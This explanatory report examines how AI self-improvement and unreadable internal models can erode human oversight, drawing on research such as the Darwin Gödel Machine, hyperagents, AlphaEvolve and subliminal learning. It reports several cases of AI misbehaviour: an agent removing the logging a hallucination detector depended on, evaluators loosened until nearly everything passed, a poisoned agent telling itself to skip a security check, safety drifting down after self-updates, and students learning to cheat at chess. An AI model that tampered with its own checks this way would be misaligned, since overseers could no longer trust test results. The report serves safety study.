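# Self-improvement and independent cognitive models in advanced AI as possible causes of lost oversight

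## What oversight requires and why two changes are said to weaken it

Oversight of artificial intelligence is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Two developments could weaken that ability. The first is AI that changes itself or wholly or partly designs or trains its successor model. When each improvement also increases the ability to make the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The second is AI that forms internal models, which people cannot read or do not share, of the world, itself and its overseers. Both raise fears of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

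Both developments are matters of degree and have already partly happened. AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, and nobody can yet fully understand what goes on inside a large model. People disagree about how far either development would have to go before oversight fails. The answer depends on what oversight involves in practice.

### How developers train, test, release and correct a model

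The models behind chatbots and AI agents are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In pre-training, a program sets these weights by giving the network billions or trillions of examples, having it predict the missing or next piece, and adjusting the weights after each error. In post-training, developers steer the model towards useful behaviour by showing it good answers or by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks score well. Because developers shape the model without designing it line by line, they find out what it does largely by trying it.

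The company tests the model with evaluations. Some measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software, and others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it reports a failed task as finished. If the company finds the results acceptable, it releases the model, usually inside a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Staff then watch for problems. They can retrain the weights, rewrite the instructions, add a filter, remove a tool, or withdraw the model and bring back the previous one.

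The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a timetable for this routine. It is part of a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests at trigger points, which may be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development, and they need not redo the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the process starts again before a significant update. This works well if a model changes in distinct steps, people know when a step has happened, and the steps are far enough apart for an assessment to finish.

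### Four needs, and what threatens each

Take an invented case. A bank lets an AI agent maintain its payment software. For the bank's engineers to oversee it, they need four things:

1. Readable behaviour or internals. The engineers can follow what the agent changes and why. They may work from its actions, from its chain of thought (the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts), or from interpretability, the research that reads a model's internal activity and explains it in human terms.
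2. Test results that still apply. The agent passed its tests in March, and the agent now at work is close enough to that one for the results to hold.
3. The power to correct. The engineers can retrain the agent, remove its access or switch it off, and the correction sticks.
4. Enough time. They can do all this before a bad payment leaves the bank, and before the agent has changed again.

If the agent rewrites its own scaffold overnight, the March test results describe an earlier version of the system, and someone has to find out whether they still apply. If its permissions let it edit the logs or the access rules, the agent can also alter the tools engineers would use to correct it. And if it changes every night while a proper review takes a week, it is seven versions further on by the time the engineers finish. Self-improvement can therefore invalidate test results, weaken engineers' ability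 to correct the agent and leave them too little time to review it, even when every change is readable.

Oversight requires people to be able to tell what an AI is pursuing, which is harder when they cannot read its internal models. The engineers might watch everything the agent does and still misjudge its goal, because several goals could explain the same series of harmless edits. The effects of the two changes also overlap somewhat. An AI that can represent the fact that it is being tested may behave differently during the test, which makes the results less reliable. A successor designed by an AI could also be harder to read than one designed by people.

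This list of needs is close to what practitioners already ask for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report has ten principles for managing AI agents, including legibility, validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight. None of the ten is named for time, though time deserves its own place once the system under review is itself changing. According to the same document, developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

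Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the race between systems and overseers as a difference:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* that has serious consequences. The second stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap *G* widens. The two researchers caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure, that a widening gap may still leave a safety margin, and that a steady gap may already be unsafe. So the formula cannot show whether oversight is adequate today, but it does show that speeding up AI and slowing down overseers have the same effect on the gap.

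### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) traces a more specific mechanism to the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1959 described using a good enough machine to design a better one.

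The most quoted version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

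The first steps are hard to fault because they follow almost directly from the definition. But the explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, to keep the process going, and the definition does not establish how fast improvement will happen. If each gain in design ability is harder to achieve than the one before, the same loop produces steady or slowing progress.

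Good also attached a condition that quotations often omit, though Gizmodo includes it. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not opposing the project. But under his condition, the overseers would get their instructions from the machine they oversee, which is an odd arrangement. Companies that use AI to check AI have taken a step toward it.

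"RSI" now refers to at least two quite different processes. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls them "hard" and "easy". In hard RSI, a single program rewrites itself, making a new version with exactly the same memories and goals but a more efficient design. For example, it might swap one type of internal component for another without wrecking itself, though the essay calls this example completely unrealistic. In easy RSI, AI becomes good enough at research to replace the human researchers in a laboratory and develops other, better AI. Another LessWrong essay, *recursive self improvement is three different things*, also includes improving the scaffold around an unchanged model, which needs no scientific breakthrough and so might be dangerous sooner.

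Companies also define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the article that RSI is years old by the looser standard, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. RSI had not happened by the stricter standard when the article appeared in September 2026. Anthropic had just reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, still under human supervision.

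For oversight, the automation of a laboratory is a more pressing case than a program that rewrites itself, but also a more hopeful one. Such a program could skip every checkpoint at once, whereas a laboratory has people who review code, approve training runs and control the computing budget. They lose oversight gradually, as AI takes over more of the steps between them.

The distinction also limits a well-known objection to the classic argument that a capable, goal-seeking system will try to improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the incentives are more complicated. If Salib is right, that is reassuring about a lone program acting on its own initiative, but much less so about a laboratory, where the company orders the improvement and the system's own incentives hardly need to matter.

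### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asked in November 2026 what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The question is more substantial than it sounds, because a laboratory's improvement loop contains a model, its scaffold, training data, automatic graders, and people who decide what to try. Which of these must be part of the "self" before the system counts as improving itself?

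Salvaggio's answer depends on the signal that marks one change as better than another. In mathematics and coding, a computer can often produce that signal, because an answer is right or wrong and a program passes or fails its tests. Salvaggio thinks training against such checks accounts for many of the recent gains, and that these gains do not show that models are advancing in the other abilities self-improvement would require. A sealed loop also needs varied input, and many copies of one model with the same training supply little variety. Salvaggio compares the likely result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

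Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 as evidence. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind human papers that were not yet public, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising that an approach had failed.

This is a good argument against a sealed loop running on today's methods, but a weaker one against recursive self-improvement in a laboratory. The experiment tested agents from a single season, and AI can change a lot in that time. In a laboratory, people can also supply the missing judgement and variety while AI does the rest, and development can still speed up a great deal. Salvaggio grants that variety could be automated, but says this would be very different from putting many agents to work on tasks a computer can grade.

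The question also helps identify where oversight happens. As long as people choose the goals, grade the hard cases and approve the training runs, they can see what is happening and stop it. Each time an automatic signal replaces a human judgement, the loop gets faster and people lose one of these points of oversight.

### Three meanings of "independent cognitive model"

The phrase "independent cognitive model" has no settled technical meaning. It can refer to three things that need not occur together.

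A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict how its surroundings behave. The bank's agent has a simple one if it can work out, before anyone runs the monthly report, that renaming a database column will break the report. The engineers should want this ability, since an agent that cannot foresee consequences is dangerous. Oversight becomes difficult when they cannot read the representation, because they then cannot tell which predicted consequences influenced a choice. The engineers are also part of the agent's surroundings, so any model it has of its overseers is part of its world model.

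An ontology is the set of concepts a system or person uses to represent the world. The agent might sort payments by a statistical pattern that bankers have no word for. Reading its internals would then help less than expected, because the engineers would find a concept they could not match to "fraud" or "error".

A self-model represents the system's own abilities, states or situation, such as which tools it has, whether it is likely to finish a task, and whether that task is a test. Casper and Mindermann report that models' awareness of being evaluated is already reducing trust in some assessments.

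The sense of "independent" that matters for oversight is independence from human concepts or from human checking. None of these definitions requires a mind with plans of its own. The danger does not require one either, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue, a system can do serious harm without being conscious or hostile.

In this report, a "world model" is an internal representation of the world that training may leave inside a system built for another job, whether or not anyone intended it. Companies such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind also use the term for systems that generate video or interactive scenes, in which developers can train robots or test driving software. People build these simulators on purpose and can watch what they produce. A simulator may also contain a world model in the first sense (a network that draws convincing falling cups may represent something like gravity), but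 the simulator's existence is not evidence about what a chatbot or a coding agent represents.

### Loss of control, whole and partial

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can regain control. The European Commission's chapter defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus reserved the term for advanced systems that "operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European definition does not imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the Singapore one suggests that it is at least very hard to undo.

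Suppose a company loses command of an agent for three days and regains it by shutting down a data centre. This would count as a loss of control under the European definition, but probably not under the Singapore definition, because regaining command was possible throughout. The stricter Singapore definition reserves the term for catastrophes and helps prevent false alarms. The looser European definition is better suited to studying oversight because it includes failures that people can still repair.

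It also leaves room for partial loss, which Stix and colleagues try to grade. They rated twelve scenarios from the literature on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), and used the results to define three degrees. A "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. People do use the term this broadly. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe concerns that range from present-day risks to existential ones, and from a system rapidly copying itself beyond its developer's control to a gradual loss of human power.

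However, a team may have lost the ability to correct a model that has behaved well so far. This case has no obvious place among the three degrees on a scale of harmful events because no harm has occurred, but the team would be helpless if the model's behaviour changed.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Any part of the loop can fail while the rest still runs. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts something they depend on. Control also comes at different levels and belongs to particular people.

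On this view, partial loss of oversight is easy to recognise. The bank's engineers might still be able to switch the agent off but no longer be able to train unwanted behaviour out of it. They might be able to correct any problem they find, but only after the payments have gone. Or the company that built the agent might still be able to change it at will, while the bank, which is responsible for the payments, cannot.

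## How an AI system can change itself or build its successor

How easily people can correct a changed system depends first on where the change is stored. If the bank's agent has written itself a bad note, an engineer can delete the note. If training has given it a bad habit, nobody can reliably remove just that habit from the weights, so the engineers have to retrain the model or go back to an older one.

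*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into four stages: the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes a change, evaluates it and puts it into effect. The paper reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for systems that can also revise the procedure behind those stages and then use the revised version, though people may still have to approve the changes. The table applies the same questions to five places where a change can be made, from shallow to deep.

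| Place of change | What goes in | What changes | Usual judge | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | Records of earlier tasks | Text the model reads before it acts | The agent itself, or the result of the task | Delete the text and every copy |
| Scaffold code | Test logs and the agent's own source code | Tools and working routine | A benchmark | Restore an earlier version |
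| Weights | Answers, grades or problems the model produced | The numbers in the network | An answer key, a running program or a model | Reload older weights |
| Training method or architecture | A working program and a score to raise | The code or hardware that trains and runs models | Automatic tests, then engineers | Easy for software, impossible for a finished chip |
| Whole successor | A base model, data, computing time | A new model | Benchmarks, then whoever releases it | Bring back the predecessor |

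*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. In nearly all of them, the system improves against a fixed standard, an automatic signal scores the changes, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. AI companies keep much of their most advanced work private, so the survey may understate their progress.

### Memory and instructions

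An agent can change how it handles later tasks without changing its model's weights. After a task, it can write down what went wrong, and its scaffold will include that note in the model's input next time. Some agents also keep libraries of "skills", which are written procedures, often with code attached, that they load for relevant tasks.

The weak point is how notes are judged, because an agent may save one based only on its own opinion. Models have been poor at writing such notes. On SkillsBench, a test cited by Chen et al., skills written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. Several 2026 systems therefore test and revise a skill before saving it.

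Changes written as text are also the easiest for people to read and remove, as long as the text stays in one place. When many agents draw on a shared library, a bad entry can spread to all of them, which Chen and colleagues consider harder to contain than a bad update to one model's weights.

### Scaffold code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. "Gödel machine" refers to a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change helps. Nobody can prove that about a practical coding agent, so the researchers test each change instead and keep many variants, as evolution does.

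The process starts with an archive containing one agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has four steps.

1. A fixed rule draws a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few working offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add. It then receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
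3. The new agent takes a coding benchmark. Ten tasks show whether it can still edit code, and agents that pass a set bar go on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents make requested changes to existing software projects, the best candidates face 200 tasks in all.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. It does not have to beat its parent.

The last rule helped produce the best SWE-bench agent. Two of that agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

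After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50% of the sampled SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from fairly ordinary engineering changes. For instance, the starting agent could only view or replace whole files, and a descendant gave itself a tool for viewing selected lines and replacing a single passage. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

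Two comparisons show that the loop mattered. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, and a version without the archive also did worse. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the starting scaffold solved 19% of a 200-task sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%. This is good evidence that the agent had not merely fitted itself to one model's quirks. The researchers found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but they warn that choosing changes only for their benchmark scores could introduce security flaws or unwanted behaviour.

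The underlying model's weights were frozen throughout, so the agent got better at using a fixed ability. The agent could not edit the archive's rules or the way the system chose parents. People wrote those, picked the benchmarks and built the first agent. They also ran everything in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with time limits, and monitored the code changes. Because the archive records which version came from which, they could trace a change and return to an earlier agent.

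### Agents that rewrite their method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at rewriting its own code. This assumption suits programming tasks, but getting better at reviewing papers does not make an agent better at rewriting its code. The system's designers also hand-wrote the step that determined what each agent should improve, and the agent could not change it.

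*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes the improvements into one program, all of which the agent could edit. The agent's score rose from 0 to 0.71 on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and from 0.06 to 0.372 on designing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. The 0 is misleading because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. On designing reward functions, the older machine did almost as well after people had adapted its instructions by hand, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the new design mostly saved that human work.

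To test whether the agents had learned how to improve, the researchers froze improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics, then used them to build agents that grade answers to mathematics-olympiad problems. They measured the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best agent produced in 50 rounds. The original procedure produced no gain, and the evolved one produced a gain of 0.63. Transferring only the evolved improvement procedure still produced a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the evolved task-solver produced 0.10.

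This is the clearest published sign of a system improving its own ability to improve. But when the researchers let agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, those that began with the inherited procedure reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inherited procedure seems to help agents improve sooner more than it raises the level they can reach. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

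One agent wrote itself a program to track scores across generations, and the agents also built a memory of past attempts. One entry describes generation 55 as accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh and generation 64 as better balanced, with a proposal to combine the two. A later entry records that the corrections had gone too far, with generation 66 accepting 94% of papers.

People still supplied the model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They also kept the agents in sandboxes and logged every code change, but such logs only help if someone notices a harmful change. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) poisoned a hyperagent's benchmark. The part of the hyperagent that makes improvements responded by adding a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later generations inherited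 the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. An engineer could have deleted the instruction in seconds, but nothing in the loop favored removing it.

According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, which leaves no natural pause for review between making a change and using it. Chen and his co-authors discuss the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves the agents' tests along with the agents. This goes further than a hyperagent because the standard for judging the agents is no longer fixed.

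### Weights trained on the model's own outputs

Self-training changes a model's weights using its own outputs. Suppose developers give a model 1,000 mathematics problems with known answers and let it write ten attempts at each. A program discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer. The developers train the model on the rest, then repeat the process with the slightly better model. STaR, an early method, used this procedure, and many later methods still follow it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop as self-improvement if it runs repeatedly without ongoing human annotation, even when separate checking programs or teacher models take part.

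Later methods leave more of the training work to the model. In self-rewarding training, the model also grades its own answers. Absolute Zero and R-Zero have the model write the problems too, so training needs no human-written tasks. In R-Zero, one copy of the model learns to pose problems at the limit of what another copy can solve, and both improve together.

The results depend heavily on the grader. Chen and colleagues rank the signals, from most to least reliable, as formal proof checkers, running code against tests, models acting as judges, and a model's own confidence. They find that self-improvement has been strongest near the top of this ranking, though they call this an observed pattern and not a measured law. Confidence is a poor signal because a model that rewards itself for confident answers gives its largest rewards to confident mistakes, which the next round of training reinforces.

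Even an accurate grader does not guarantee successful training. A grader that checks only final answers accepts correct answers reached by luck through faulty reasoning. The survey also reports a study of coding models in which the reward was a real pass-or-fail check. The success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero.

In the basic recipe, people still choose the starting model and the problems, decide how to check answers, and set the length of training. In the zero-data methods, they no longer choose the problems. People can save the weights at intervals and reload an older set to undo all the changes made since. But reloading also discards everything useful the model has learned in that time, and usually nobody can separate the useful changes from the unwanted ones. With test-time training, a growing family of methods that adjust weights while the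 model is in use, people would also have to save and compare versions during deployment.

### Training methods and hardware: AlphaEvolve

Pu and his co-authors write a learning system as

$$h = \mathcal{A}(B, E)$$

where *E* is the experience the system learns from, *h* is the behaviour it ends up with, and *B* is its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that decide which of the many behaviours consistent with the data it settles on. Self-training supplies new *E*. A new architecture or training algorithm alters *B*, so that the same data can produce a different model. There is also a humbler kind of change, which leaves both alone and makes the computation cheaper.

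The best-known results from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, also make computation more efficient. AlphaEvolve runs on the company's Gemini models and has improved the systems that train them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how people begin by writing instructions, a working program and an evaluator that scores any replacement. Gemini models then propose edits, the evaluator runs and ranks the results, and the best programs go into a database that supplies material for the next proposals.

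Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported these gains:

- a 23% speed-up of a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%;
- a speed-up of up to 32.5% in an implementation of FlashAttention, a routine that many language models rely on;
- a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources;
- a simpler arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip.

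Speeding up the routine by 23% cut training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. Even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%. There is a real feedback loop here, since Gemini helped speed up the training of Gemini. But a model trained in 1% less time is no better at finding the next saving unless Google uses the freed computing power to improve it.

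According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers regularly use the tool to design the next generation of TPUs, and it found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, where earlier efforts had taken people months. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described one circuit now built into those chips as "so counterintuitive yet efficient". In 2025 the company had praised the scheduling rule partly because engineers could read it. Readability matters less for a circuit if people can verify that it computes the right function, and VentureBeat reported that TPU designers validated the 2025 circuit change. This validation has to happen before manufacture because Google cannot edit a finished chip, whereas it can quickly withdraw a scheduling rule.

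People put more work into the evaluator than the short description suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining goals and constraints before AlphaEvolve gave them valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They would do a small trial run, test the results on data the search had not used, work out why those results fell short of the score, and only then launch a larger run.

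Other systems do alter *B*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent edit the training script of a small language model for two days. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. According to Karpathy, quoted by Garry's List, the human edits the instructions and the agent edits about 630 lines of code, including the network's architecture. Each run lasts five minutes, and the agent saves every successful change as a separate entry in the project's history, so people can reverse it. The agent was tuning a much weaker model, not itself. POISE, one of the 2026 systems in the survey by Chen et al., searches for new reinforcement-learning algorithms for training language models. These algorithms could in principle train the successors of the model doing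 the searching.

### A whole successor

Building a successor combines choosing data, writing and running the training code, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The closest published example is *A-Evolve-Training*, from Amazon (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents carried out the entire post-training of an open Nvidia model, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron, over several weeks without human intervention. The resulting model scored 0.86 in a public contest on logic puzzles and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

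Each round used eight identical agents. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent collected the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search plan for the next round. An earlier design had failed. In it, specialist agents passed work to one another like a human team.

Midway through, the agents raised their internal test score to record highs of 0.93 to 0.94, while the contest score stayed at 0.84 to 0.85. The meta agent then changed its plan and asked for changes that might lower the internal score if they raised the contest score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery by the system. It is impressive, but people had already told the meta agent, in rules it could read but not edit, that the contest score was authoritative and that a gap between the two scores was a signal to watch.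 The loop also checked the contest score after each round, so 0.86 is not quite an independent test result.

People had also built and checked the starting setup, including the base model, the data pipeline, the training code and the evaluation code. Every round began from that same setup, even after a better recipe was found. The newly trained puzzle-solver did not take over training the next model, so this was closer to automated development of a successor than to a line of self-improving models. The same system has since post-trained models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there is no human result to compare them with.

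Agents have done much worse elsewhere. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports results from PostTrainBench, in which agents try to turn four small base models into useful ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the developers' released versions of these models averaged 29%. Versions trained by GPT-5.4 agents averaged about 3% at best, and the AutoTrainess system's added guidance did not improve that score. The problems are hard for small models, and newer agents may do better, but the contrast with Amazon's near-tie is large. Amazon's carefully prepared setup and narrow target probably explain some of the difference.

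A successor is harder to undo once it has written training data, revised the test code or helped to build the model after it. Its developer can bring back the previous model, but people also have to find the successor's contributions and decide which to keep.

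## Why safety evidence can fail after each change

When a developer brings back an older model, its old test results apply again because it is the same model that the testers examined. Until someone tests a new version, the case for its safety rests on its resemblance to the previous one. That case can fail for three reasons: the change may alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch, the system may have edited the safeguard that should have caught the problem, or the new version may have inherited a flaw from the model that helped to train it.

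### A test result describes one version

Suppose the bank's agent refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in March. That result describes one combination of weights, instructions, memory and tools. A change made for an unrelated purpose may still affect refusals. Pu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B complied with more prohibited requests after a single pass of training on harmless examples. An agent's behaviour can also shift while its weights stay fixed, for example as its library of skills grows.

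When a revised system passes its old tests, that is only weak evidence that its behaviour hasn't changed. In another experiment from the same survey, the tests that came with a small coding agent rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour. A purpose-built set rejected 59.9%, but it also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that left its behaviour unchanged. A change in behaviour need not be harmful, so these figures measure how well the tests detect change, not how well they detect danger.

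Yang and colleagues point out that fixed tests also go out of date as models improve. If the March agent failed to get round the bank's access rules, that is only weak evidence that a more capable version would fail too.

### Agents that drift while they improve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures this drift in agents that update themselves. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour, even without an attacker. It examines changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow separately.

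The most striking result involves an agent's memory. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and saved strategies it had written for later use. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without those strategies and 54.4% with them. Some of the drop may come from having pages of coding advice in the model's input, regardless of who wrote them. The cause hardly matters to an overseer, since the agent would be working with those pages anyway.

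The change made in the workflow experiment would pass a casual review. A search program started with a single call to a model and optimised the workflow for coding scores. After 20 rounds, the workflow made three independent attempts and then combined them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues traced part of the damage to the combining step, which tended to favour the more detailed answer, because more detail can make a response to a request for malicious code more harmful.

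Drift also happened at different speeds. In models that trained themselves with Absolute Zero, the share of safe responses declined gradually over 200 training steps, although the training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable for about 50 rounds but had deteriorated sharply by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Occasional tests might catch the gradual decline, but the sudden one could easily happen between tests.

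Simple repairs helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Several of these tests were small (the customer-service agent was given ten questions at a time), and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Experience also doesn't always make agents more harmful. Pu and colleagues describe a web agent that took fewer unsafe actions when its memory held examples of refusals, though it also turned down more legitimate requests. Engineers can learn whether an agent has become more or less safe only by testing it again.

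### Safeguards that the system can edit

A passed test is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{faulty})}$$

Suppose one new version in a hundred is faulty, sound versions always pass the safety test, and faulty ones pass one time in ten. A pass then raises the odds that a version is sound from 99 to 1 to 990 to 1. If the system can loosen the test until every version passes, a pass leaves the odds at 99 to 1, but the engineers see the same result in both cases.

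Something like this has happened in experiments. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that rewrites its own scaffold, also had it try to reduce tool hallucination, in which an agent reports using a tool that it never ran. A hidden detector searched the agent's logs for such cases. According to Pu and colleagues, one candidate removed the logging that the detector relied on without correcting the behaviour. In another system, the evaluator and the agent's skills evolved together. When researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, almost every report passed the quality check, while a separate score for skills went up.

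Neither case requires an intention to deceive. A search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep a change that weakens the scoring, if it can make one. Developers can prevent the search from modifying the tests, but the logging case suggests they must also protect everything the tests depend on.

### Subliminal learning

Locking the tests does nothing about flaws that enter through training data. Cloud and colleagues described a striking example in 2025, which they named subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

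1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction, and then ask for its favourite animal.

The student model often names the owl. This transfer usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. In the original work, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

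Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested the condition with a skill, letter counting. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed every answer that mentioned letters or spelling. A student from the same base model, trained on the remaining answers, improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when only part of its network was trained. A control student trained on an ordinary model's answers scored 26.6%. A student from a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its own control, although direct training raised that model's score to 80.9%.

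One explanation is that the owl instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's output pushes a network with the same starting weights in that direction too. This explanation may be incomplete, because a single such shift reproduced the students' new skills less fully than subliminal learning did.

Harmful tendencies can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the state of the game, and trained students on its number lists. The students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. In both experiments the students learned from the teacher's probabilities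 for each next token (a word or piece of a word), which carry more information than the finished text. Students trained on the text alone followed the French rule at most 17% of the time, and reaching that rate took a dataset fifty times larger.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Many of them fine-tune models with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and that it generally faded when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

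Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected the claim about LoRA in November. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats, so training all the weights does not guarantee protection when the dataset is large.

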